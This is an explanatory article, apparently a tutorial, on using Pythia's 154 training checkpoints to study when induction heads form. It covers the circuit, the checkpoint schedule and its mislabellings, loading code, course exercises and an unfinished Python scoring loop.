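# Pythia training checkpoints in exercises on how model internals develop

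## Induction heads, checkpoints and the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released in 2023 to help researchers study how such models develop during training. Developers often publish only the finished model, but EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which are copies saved throughout training, along with the training text and the order in which the models received it. A student can therefore examine a model while its weights are still random and again as its abilities appear.

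A developmental exercise runs the same measurement on several of these saved copies and plots the results against the amount of training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the general approach to a neuroscientist learning what a part of the brain does by watching it develop. Such exercises centre on the induction head, a small mechanism for repeating text, and understanding it requires some knowledge of the parts of a language model.

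### Tokens, loss and checkpoints

A language model processes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A common word usually takes one token and a rarer word several. The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". All Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so a given sentence produces the same tokens in each of them.

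Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. A training curve plots the average loss over a very large number of tokens, so a new skill that affects only a few of them, such as arithmetic, may hardly show.

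Training begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, calculates the loss, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. One step in Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point during training. It is a complete working model that anyone can load later and run on new text.

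### Layers and attention heads

The Pythia models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each position as a communication channel, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this channel and adds its output to it, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

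Most of this processing stays within a single position, but attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores the current position's query against the key at that position and at every earlier one. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

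Elhage and colleagues emphasise that this operation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. An induction head needs a particular arrangement of each part.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

In the input "A B C A B ?", each letter stands for any token. The obvious continuation is C, but only because C followed "A B" earlier in the input. A model that relied only on which tokens tend to follow B in its training text would have no basis for predicting C.

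Two heads working in sequence can find the answer. The first is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the identity of that token forward. Each position then carries a mark of what preceded it:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
| 3 | C | follows B |
| 4 | A | follows C |
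| 5 | B | follows A |

The second is the induction head proper, in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is B, and the head's query matches keys that carry the mark "follows B". Only position 3, which holds C, has that mark, so most of the attention goes there and the head's output raises the probability of C as the next token. One position earlier, at the second A, the head attends to position 2 in the same way and predicts B.

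Elhage and colleagues describe the central mechanism as a shift of the key by one token, so that the query matches on B but the matching key is at the token after B. They call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads in their models attend to a special token at the start of the input and have no significant effect.

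This minimal circuit compares only one token. In "A B C D B E A B ?", both C and E follow an earlier B, so matching on B alone cannot distinguish them, even though the A before the final B favours C. Some of the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined also have a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match a longer sequence.

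Heads could also produce the same behaviour by passing along information about positions and calculating where to attend, but this requires the residual stream to hold each token's position. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which introduce position only when a head compares queries with keys, so its models are expected to use a previous-token head instead.

The circuit is useful in ordinary text wherever something recurs, and names are a clear example. "Dursley", in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, is split into several tokens. Once the name has appeared, an induction head can help predict the rest of it from the first token. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Statistics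 about English could not have helped with this, so repeated random tokens are a good test of whether a head performs induction.

Larger models also contain looser versions of induction heads. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a poem, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches on the vowel sound and then copies as a literal induction head would. They found that heads in early layers often copy literally and that the fuzzier kind appears from the middle layers on. A measurement of exact repetition can miss the fuzzier kind, so a low score is weak evidence that a head does nothing related to induction.

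### Why the circuit needs two layers

The score a head gives to an earlier position depends on the content of that position and of the current one. Before any attention has taken place, position 3 in the example holds only C, with no record that B came before it, so a query about B cannot single it out. Another head has to write that record first. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's output, so this previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head.

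A one-layer model can still copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found heads that help with words such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", the head attends to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predicts "alph". This resembles induction, but it relies on an association between particular tokens learned in training, so it does not work for arbitrary pairs.

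Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, for each token in a sequence of length *n*, the model must output whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence. They measure the size of a one-layer transformer as the product *hmp*, where *h* is the number of heads, *m* is the embedding dimension (the length of its vectors) and *p* is the number of bits of numerical precision. To solve the task, *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

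The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob wants one of them. If only Alice may send a message, she can't learn which bit he wants, so she has to send at least *k* bits. The proof turns this puzzle into a sequence of Alice's bits in which Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. At that last position, a model that solves the induction task must output the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

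In a one-layer transformer, though, Alice's bits affect a head's output at the last position only through one weighted average and one total weight. She can send those for all heads in a message whose length is proportional to *hmp*. If *hmp* were much smaller than *k*, this message would be shorter than the minimum Bob needs to get his answer. Since the sequence has 2*k* + 1 tokens, *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length.

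The theorem concerns how a model's size must grow with input length, and it is a weak constraint at Pythia's scale. A single layer with the dimensions of Pythia-70M has 8 heads and an embedding dimension of 512. At 16 bits of precision, the product of these three numbers is 65,536, well above the input length of 2,048 tokens, so a bound of this kind does not rule out such a layer. Trained models provide better evidence that one layer fails in practice. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on a version of the task that two-layer transformers could learn.

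### The Pythia suite

In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). They trained one model of each size on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and computer code. They trained the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

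| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

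Each Pythia model is named for its total parameter count, which includes the embedding tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Those tables hold nearly three quarters of the parameters in the 70M model but about 4 per cent in the 12B model, so Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the count without embeddings for most analyses. Depth also does not always increase with size. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and a third as many attention heads in total.

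Every model trained for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens. That is slightly less than one pass through the full Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy, which contains 207 billion tokens. Within each set of eight models, all sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between the 70M and 12B models cannot come from a difference in training data. Comparing models across the two sets also changes the training data.

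Biderman and colleagues built the suite to study how language models develop during training and how those patterns change with size. They had surveyed existing model families and found none that combined public models and data, a known and consistent training order, and a consistent design across a wide range of sizes. Checkpoints were also scarce. The minimum per model was 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, compared with 154 for Pythia, whose checkpoints are closest together at the start of training. The project's README, in a copy kept by ecosyste.ms, lists the intended research fields as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), learning dynamics, and ethics and transparency.

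To serve these purposes, Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They kept design choices that they expected to hurt the smaller models, although those models performed about as well as OPT models of equal size. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the group also retrained the whole suite after an early release because batch sizes and learning-rate schedules (plans for how large each weight adjustment should be) had differed between model sizes.

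EleutherAI has since added models of 14 and 31 million parameters, after interpretability researchers asked for something smaller with the same training setup, according to its card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*. *PolyPythias* (2025) added further training runs with other random seeds. Even the 14M model has six layers, so every Pythia model is deep enough to form induction heads. A student who wants a one-layer model for comparison has to train one or find it elsewhere.

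## The checkpoint schedule and the course exercises built on it

EleutherAI saved every Pythia model at the same 154 points in training. The first checkpoint, at step 0, contains the random initial weights. Ten more come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. After that there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to the finished model at step 143,000.

Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so multiplying that number by the step number gives the total tokens the model has processed. The index in the table is the checkpoint's place in the list of 154, counting from zero.

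| Step | Index | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.10 million | 0.0007% |
| 128 | 8 | 268 million | 0.09% |
| 256 | 9 | 537 million | 0.18% |
| 512 | 10 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 13 | 6.29 billion | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20.97 billion | 7.0% |
| 90,000 | 100 | 188.7 billion | 62.9% |
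| 143,000 | 153 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

From step 1,000 onwards, the index is the number of thousands of steps plus 10.

Published token counts are worth checking against this arithmetic. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (Xu, 2026) tracks attention heads through the training of Pythia 1B and two other models. Its list of checkpoints gives 8.4 million tokens for step 8 and 67 million for step 64, both half of what the batch size implies. The other Pythia entries are correct.

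Because of the doubling, 11 of the 154 checkpoints fall within the first 0.4 per cent of training. The gap from step 512 to step 1,000 covers about 1.02 billion tokens, and every later gap covers 2.10 billion, so each later gap adds proportionally less to the model's total training. The total doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but grows by less than 1 per cent between steps 142,000 and 143,000.

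Students usually plot such results on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of training takes up the same width. They can keep the spacing roughly even after step 512 by using steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. Together with the checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, that makes 18. Step 0 has no position on a logarithmic axis, so it is simplest to show the untrained model's score as a horizontal line.

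### Loading a checkpoint

Hugging Face, the website that hosts the Pythia models, keeps each one in a repository with a separate branch for every checkpoint. The branch name is "step" followed by the step number. Hugging Face's Transformers library takes this name as the `revision`:

```python
from transformers import GPTNeoXForCausalLM

early = GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "EleutherAI/pythia-160m", revision="step1000")
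```

Without a revision, the same call loads the finished model. In its model card for Pythia-70M, EleutherAI uses step 3,000 as the example and calls it the third checkpoint. It was the third in the first release of Pythia, whose checkpoints began at step 1,000, but it is the fourteenth on the current schedule.

Anyone who wants to study attention heads also needs the values that the model computes along the way. TransformerLens, a library that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote, makes these easy to record and change. It accepts a checkpoint's index or its value, which for Pythia is the step number. On the 154-point schedule, both of these calls should load step 1,000:

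```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

a = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("pythia-160m", checkpoint_index=11)
b = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("pythia-160m", checkpoint_value=1000)
```

With Pythia, it is safer to choose a checkpoint by its step number than by its index. The step number means the same thing in both libraries, and a step that does not exist should fail to load, whereas a mistaken index loads another checkpoint without warning. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda recommends the index because some model families label their checkpoints by steps and others by tokens.

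Nanda's overview of checkpointed models in the notebook leaves out Pythia, so it offers no schedule to compare with. The function `get_checkpoint_labels` returns all of a model's checkpoint labels and whether they are steps or tokens, according to the reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*. It raises an error if the model has no checkpoints. A student can print this list at the top of a notebook to see which step each index refers to.

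Older tutorials that use `HookedTransformer` will eventually stop working. The developers deprecated it in version 3.0 and plan to remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, though existing code will run throughout version 3. TransformerLens' migration guide replaces the old call with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, which takes the model's Hugging Face name. The new loader accepts a checkpoint's revision name as well as its index or value, according to the reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*. This is more convenient because a student can use "step1000" in both TransformerLens and Hugging Face Transformers.

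### Mislabelled steps and older releases

The offset of 10 between the index and the number of thousands of steps has led to a published mistake. In the *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide for people starting interpretability research, a code example loads Pythia-410M with `checkpoint_index=100` and labels the result "Step 100,000" in a comment. On the 154-point schedule, index 100 is step 90,000, and step 100,000 is index 110.

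An error of 10,000 steps matters little that late in training, but the same guide also compares an "early" model at index 10 with a "late" one at index 143. Index 10 is step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, but anyone who reads the index as thousands of steps would take it to be step 10,000, after 21 billion tokens. Index 143 is step 133,000, which is 10,000 steps short of the finished model. The guide gives the available indices as 0 to 143, although it also states that each model has 154 checkpoints.

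In the first release of Pythia, some branch names give twice the real step number. The models from this release are still on Hugging Face, with "v0" at the end of their names. EleutherAI trained the v0 models of 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters for 71,500 steps on batches of about 4 million tokens, twice the current size. It saved them every 500 steps and then doubled the step numbers in the branch names so that a given name would mean the same amount of text at every model size. For example, "step1000" of the 1.4B v0 model is really step 500, according to the copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms.

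Those labels work for a plot against tokens but are wrong for a plot against weight updates, since the model had received only half as many updates as the label indicates. The v0 models also have no checkpoints before 2.1 billion tokens, so they are a poor choice for studying anything that forms early. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance between the two releases and recommends the current one to new users.

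Papers and forum posts from before 2023 may also use the models' old names. In January 2023, EleutherAI renamed 19M to 70M, 125M to 160M, 350M to 410M, and 13B to 12B.

The two smallest models need extra care because the contents of their repositories may have changed. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned web page, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. They now hold models trained on the standard Pile, and the older models have moved to repositories with names ending in "deduped". EleutherAI's card for the deduplicated 14M model conflicts with this account, since it describes that model as having no standard counterpart. Using the 70M model avoids the problem. A student who needs the 14M model can record the exact commit, the identifier that Hugging Face assigns to each version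 of a repository, so that others can load the same files later.

### Numerical precision

Storing a model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory they take up but allows a much narrower range of values. Xu found that the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B had to run in 32 bits, although 16 bits were enough for the two other models in the study.

Xu scores a head by dividing the attention it pays to a target token by its baseline attention to other tokens. Xu reports that in the nearly random early models, the baseline fell below the smallest number the 16-bit format can represent, which left the ratio undefined.

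This explanation is somewhat puzzling, because a head that spread its attention evenly over Xu's sequences of 256 tokens would give each token about 0.004, which 16 bits can represent easily. The failure may therefore depend on how the code calculates the baseline, or on values elsewhere in the model. Pythia 1B is also the only model in the suite that EleutherAI did not train in the ordinary 16-bit format. According to the copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI used bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, because an attempt in the ordinary format ended in a severe loss spike.

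For an exercise on small models, 32-bit numbers take little extra computing power and remove the doubt about precision. TransformerLens uses them by default. In the Transformers library, it is best to request them explicitly, since the files may hold 16-bit numbers. A measure that averages attention without dividing by a baseline is also less likely to fail in this way.

### Download size and running time

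The 160M model is a practical size for a first exercise. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m* repository lists a 375 MB weights file, and an older version of the repository lists a 700 MB one. These sizes fit 16-bit and 32-bit storage of the model's 162 million parameters, plus about 50 MB of other data in each file. If the checkpoint branches use one of these two formats, ten checkpoints would take 3.75 to 7 GB, and all 154 would take 58 to 108 GB.

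The small Python library *lm-checkpoints*, by oskarvanderwal, loops over the checkpoints of a Pythia model and can delete each one after use, so disk space need not limit the number of checkpoints. A second run then has to download them all again, so it is worth saving the measurements from each checkpoint before the loop moves on.

The running time depends on the test. A typical test for induction heads might use 50 sequences of 100 tokens, or 5,000 tokens in total. Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The input embedding table doesn't count towards this because the program only looks up values in it, so the 160M model needs about 0.25 billion operations per token and 1.2 trillion for the whole test. A laptop processor that performs 50 billion operations a second would need about 25 seconds per checkpoint, or around four minutes for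 ten. A graphics processor should finish all ten in a few seconds.

Downloading would then take longer than measuring. At 100 megabits per second, ten checkpoints download in 5 to 10 minutes. Including time to load the files into memory, the whole exercise should take at most half an hour on an ordinary laptop. These are calculated estimates, and no one seems to have published measured times for this exact task.

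The *Model Selection Guide* gives a speed of about 0.5 tokens per second for Pythia-160M without a graphics processor, which looks far too low to use for planning, even if it refers to generating text one token at a time. It would mean only about 0.12 billion operations per second, some 400 times slower than the laptop in the estimate above. At 0.5 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens would take nearly three hours and ten checkpoints more than a day.

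Memory becomes the main constraint with larger models. The same guide lists about 1 GB of graphics memory for the 160M model, 2 GB for 410M, 5 GB for 1B and 48 GB for 12B. The 48 GB is just enough to hold 12 billion parameters at 32 bits each, leaving no room for the values the model computes while running.

### The Neural Mechanics assignment

The Bau Lab's course Neural Mechanics, at Northeastern University, includes a complete assignment built around Pythia's checkpoints. Each student project follows one concept throughout the course. In weeks 1 to 8, students study how a fully trained model represents and processes that concept. In week 9, they use the checkpoints to find when the relevant circuit, a set of components that work together on a task, first appears during training.

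Students can choose among three approaches, and the recommended one is to apply their earlier methods to Pythia's public checkpoints. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on text in which their concept appears often, and save checkpoints as they go. The third approach is to train a small model from scratch on a simplified task. Using Pythia requires no training, but according to the course notes, it limits students to the checkpoints that exist.

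The Bau Lab asks for 8 to 15 checkpoints, preferably with logarithmic spacing, and tells students to include some from before and some from after the circuit emerges. It suggests four measurements at each one:

- **Probe accuracy.** A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from the model's internal vectors. Its accuracy indicates when the concept becomes available in a simple form.
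- **Ablation effects.** Ablation removes or zeroes a component. If performance then falls, the model was relying on that component.
- **The logit lens.** This method converts the vectors in a middle layer directly into next-token predictions, so students can see how early in the stack the right answer appears.
- **Path patching.** Students replace the signal that passes from one component to another and measure the effect, which tests whether the two are working together.

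Students then hand in their notebook and its plots of these measurements against the training step, with any sudden changes marked. In a written analysis, they must state when the circuit forms, whether it forms suddenly or gradually, and whether its parts appear in sequence. They also compare the timing with the loss curve and try to explain why the circuit forms when it does.

Part of that explanation concerns competing mechanisms. The course's example is grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. The week's required reading includes a study of grokking in a small transformer that learned modular addition. The circuit behind the model's ability to generalise had been growing for a long time while memorisation still dominated, even though the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Students therefore look for signs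 that one mechanism is replacing another, even if performance appears flat.

The assignment needs one practical correction. The Bau Lab's sample steps are 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000, and Pythia has no checkpoint at step 100 or step 300. The nearest are 128 and 256. The sample also contains only seven steps, one fewer than the minimum. A workable list of ten for Pythia would be:

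128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 143,000.

Six of these fall within the first 2.1 per cent of training. This is deliberate, because the exercise is about induction heads, which appear at around 2 billion tokens according to the course notes, close to Pythia's step 1,000. They form earlier in a two-layer model that Nanda examines in the TransformerLens notebook, between about 200 and 500 million tokens, equivalent to Pythia steps 95 to 238.

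For other concepts, students cannot know in advance which checkpoints lie before and after the change. It makes sense to first run one measurement that needs little compute on a widely spaced set of checkpoints, and then add every available checkpoint around the point where the result changes fastest. Methods that need more compute, such as path patching, can wait until students have located the change. The course notes similarly recommend against running every analysis on every checkpoint.

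Timing is weaker evidence than the notes imply. They suggest that a circuit is likely to be necessary for a task if it forms when the ability emerges. But many things change at once in early training, so a circuit and an ability can develop together without either causing the other. The ablation measurements test this more directly, because they show whether performance at a given checkpoint depends on the component.

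The notes also list four signs of a phase change, a large change in a measured property over a short stretch of training. The measure moves quickly, related measures move with it, the model behaves differently before and after, and the change occurs at a similar point in runs with other random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The required work covers the first three signs but uses only one seed. A student who does only this work can describe a sudden change in one model but cannot tell whether its timing is typical.

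The in-class exercise for the same week uses a different family of models, OLMo. Students spend an hour finding out when a model begins to understand puns. They choose 8 to 10 checkpoints between step 1,000 and the end of training and access them through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large models remotely. They test each checkpoint on 10 to 15 puns they collected earlier in the course. One test is whether the model completes "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with "interest". They also apply a probe that separates puns from other sentences, and note when its accuracy passes 70 and then 90 per cent.

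OLMo suits this question because its training lasts much longer. The 1B model that Xu studied processed about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia, and humour may well need a more capable model than a small Pythia. But the first public checkpoint of that OLMo model comes after 2 billion tokens. Pythia has 11 checkpoints before that point, so it is more useful for studying structures that form early. Students who move from the class exercise to the project also have to choose new training steps, since most of the late steps they used for OLMo come after Pythia's training ends.

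### Replicating the induction phase change

Outside a formal course, the closest exercise is a problem Nanda set for people entering the field, which is to replicate the induction phase change in the checkpointed models available through TransformerLens. In this phase change, first reported by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads appear over a short period in training and the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Nanda rated the problem among the easier ones, at A to B on a difficulty scale that reaches D.

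Nanda advises writing code for a two-layer attention-only model, then changing the model's name to repeat the analysis on others. The measuring code should work on those models too, because TransformerLens converts every model to a similar format. The checkpoints must be chosen separately for each model family, because each family follows its own schedule.

| Models | Checkpoints per model | Labels | Length of training |
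|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 | Steps | 299.9 billion tokens |
| Nanda's models with one to four layers | About 200 | Tokens | 22 billion tokens |
| Nanda's older models trained on the Pile | About 100 | Steps | 15 billion tokens |
| Stanford's versions of GPT-2 Small and Medium | 600 | Steps | Not listed in the notebook |

A short demonstration in the notebook shows the danger. Nanda loads a two-layer model's checkpoints at indices 10, 25, 35 and 60, along with the last one. They fall at roughly 22 million, 200 million, 500 million, 1.6 billion and 21.8 billion tokens, so they closely surround the change. In Pythia, the same indices are steps 512, 15,000, 25,000 and 50,000, and the first two come after 1.07 billion and 31.5 billion tokens.

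If a student changed only the model's name, the code would run without an error and draw a plausible curve. It would show weak induction at the first point and strong induction at the second, with no measurement in between. The jump would look like a phase change even if induction had risen gradually over 30 billion tokens. Choosing checkpoints by their token counts prevents this, and the first table in this section gives suitable Pythia steps.

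Nanda also recommends studying the finished model before its history. For induction heads, this means first measuring every head at step 143,000, then following the high-scoring ones backwards through training. The student can also record the other heads at every checkpoint, to avoid missing any that perform induction early but may do something else by the end. Xu screened every head in Pythia 1B and the two other models at each checkpoint and found such turnover in all three.

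The Stanford models have an advantage for this problem because there are five of each size, differing only in their seed, and each has nearly four times as many checkpoints as a Pythia model. However, they come in only two sizes, while students can do the same exercise on Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

### Training a model for the exercise

Students who train their own small model can save it as often as they like. The Bau Lab's version uses a two-layer transformer and a simplified task, and lets students repeat the run with several seeds. For induction heads, a suitable task is to predict repeated sequences of random tokens. Nanda has suggested this too, since a small attention-only model trained on such sequences also goes through a sudden change. Nanda advises saving more often near the start and fixing the seed, so that students can later repeat the run and save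 extra checkpoints where something interesting happened.

Training a small model and studying Pythia's checkpoints answer different questions. In the small model, repetition is the whole task, so there is strong pressure to learn induction and little else to learn. The student can see the change in fine detail and alter the data to find out what causes it. Pythia was trained on ordinary text, in which exact repetition is only one of many useful patterns. Its checkpoints can show whether induction heads still form and how they fit in with everything else the model is learning, but only at the training steps EleutherAI saved.

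Another option is to retrain a Pythia model with more closely spaced checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* because they considered the released checkpoints too far apart to study a brief dip in performance. They trained the 160M architecture for 10,000 steps on the deduplicated Pile and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. Their schedule has 69 checkpoints up to step 3,000, compared with 14 in the released suite.

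This takes far more computing than the other exercises. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10,000 steps require about 16 million trillion operations. A data-centre graphics processor sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would take nearly two days. That may be feasible for a final project, but it is too long for a weekly assignment. Dahiya and Blondin have published their checkpoints on Hugging Face, and students can load them by revision name, like EleutherAI's.

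The new run used a different seed from the old one, so its checkpoints do not show the same training in more detail. Dahiya and Blondin compared the two models' losses on text that neither had trained on. The losses differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, the first checkpoint they compared, but never by more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. The largest difference is therefore close to where induction heads should appear, according to the course notes. A student who combines the two runs should plot them as separate curves rather than fill gaps in one with points from the other.

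## Measuring induction heads as they form

In the core exercise, a program draws T tokens at random, repeats them in the same order, and runs every checkpoint on the same 2T tokens. A model that performs induction can predict every token of the second copy except the first. At each checkpoint, the student records how every attention head distributes its attention and how well the model predicts each token.

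### Scoring each head

A head's attention on one input is a square table A, where A[t, s] is the weight the head gives to position s from position t, and each row sums to 1. In the second copy, the current token last appeared T positions earlier, so the token that followed it is T − 1 positions back. The induction score is the average of A[t, t − (T − 1)] over all positions t in the second copy and all sequences.

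Suppose T is 4 and the input is "K M P R K M P R". The target is then always three positions back:

| Position t | Current token | Target position | Token at target | Attention to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | 2 | M | 0.90 |
| 6 | M | 3 | P | 0.80 |
| 7 | P | 4 | R | 0.85 |
| 8 | R | 5 | K | 0.65 |

This head's induction score is 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly would give its targets 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, for a score of 0.16.

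A head can too easily score well on an input this short by chance. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) simulated random attention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* and found that with a context of 8 tokens, a weight had to reach 0.35 to stand out from chance at the 1 per cent level. With T at 50, attention spread evenly across the tokens scores only about 0.014, so a score of 0.80 is clearly above chance.

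The previous-token score is the average of A[t, t − 1], the attention from position t to the one just before it. A previous-token head scores near 1 and an induction head scores near 0. Both scores come from the same run of the model.

Researchers mostly use T = 50 but differ in the details. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses 1,000 sequences of 50 distinct tokens, each preceded by a start-of-document token, and reuses the same sequences at every checkpoint. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) stops the second copy one token early and averages over T − 1 positions. Of these details, reusing the sequences matters most for a developmental exercise, because any change in a score must then come from the model.

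### Loss on the second copy

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether the model uses it. The behavioural measure is the average loss on the second copy minus the average loss on the first. This difference is near zero when repetition does not help the model and strongly negative when it does. Subtracting the loss on the first copy also cancels some unrelated changes, such as the rise in loss on rare tokens in both copies as the model learns which tokens are common in English.

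If the program draws tokens uniformly from 20,000 candidates, no model can average a loss below ln(20,000), about 9.9, on the first copy. On the second copy, a model could do better without induction by assigning equal probability to every token it has already seen. With 384 tokens per copy, this gives a loss of ln(384), about 5.95. Only a loss clearly below 5.95 is evidence that the model uses the order of the tokens.

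The second baseline depends on T. With 50 tokens per copy it falls to ln(50), about 3.9, so a model's loss could fall by 6 between the copies just because it favours tokens it has seen before. The second-copy loss is therefore worth plotting alongside the difference.

Accuracy is a slower measure because it counts only the cases in which the right token ranks first. A model that has moved the right token from 50,000th place to second has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero. In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the average rank of the right token improved at about the same time as the best head's induction score, while accuracy on the second copy rose slightly later.

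### The TransformerLens demonstration

The TransformerLens notebook contains both parts of the exercise but doesn't combine them. It calculates induction scores for every head in two finished models, GPT-2 Small and a smaller version of it. For the checkpoints, it measures only the second-copy loss.

The demonstration uses the five checkpoints listed earlier, from a two-layer model called solu-2l. The second-copy loss drops sharply between the second checkpoint, at 200 million tokens, and the third, at 500 million. This loss reflects one narrow skill, so the drop is a separate observation from the bump in the overall training loss curve.

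Nanda notes that the change comes much earlier than in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, where it happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Nanda does not explain why. Training settings may account for part of the gap, since Aoyama and colleagues later found that induction heads form after fewer tokens with smaller batches or shorter contexts.

The test is deliberately rough. The reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.evals* module gives the defaults as four sequences of 384 tokens, each repeated once, with a special token at the start. Four sequences are enough to show a drop of several units of loss, but more would be better for comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

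### Adapting the code to Pythia

The demonstration's five checkpoints would be poorly placed for Pythia even after conversion into Pythia steps, because the change comes later there. The ten steps suggested for the Bau Lab assignment are a better choice. This loop records both scores and both losses for Pythia-160M:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

T, N = 50, 50
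torch.manual_seed(0)
copy = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (N, T))
t = torch.arange(T + 1, 2 * T + 1)   # positions in the second copy
results = {}

for step in [128, 256, 512, 1000, 2000, 3000,
             10000, 30000, 100000, 143000]:
    model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(
        "pythia-160m", checkpoint_value=step)
    start = torch.full((N, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
    tokens = torch.cat([start, copy, copy], dim=1)
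    with torch.no_grad():
        logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(
            tokens, names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("pattern"))
        loss = model.loss_fn(logits, tokens, per_token=True)
    A = torch.stack([cache["pattern", layer]
                     for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers)])
    results[step] = {
        "induction": A[..., t, t - (T - 1)].mean(dim=(1, 3)),
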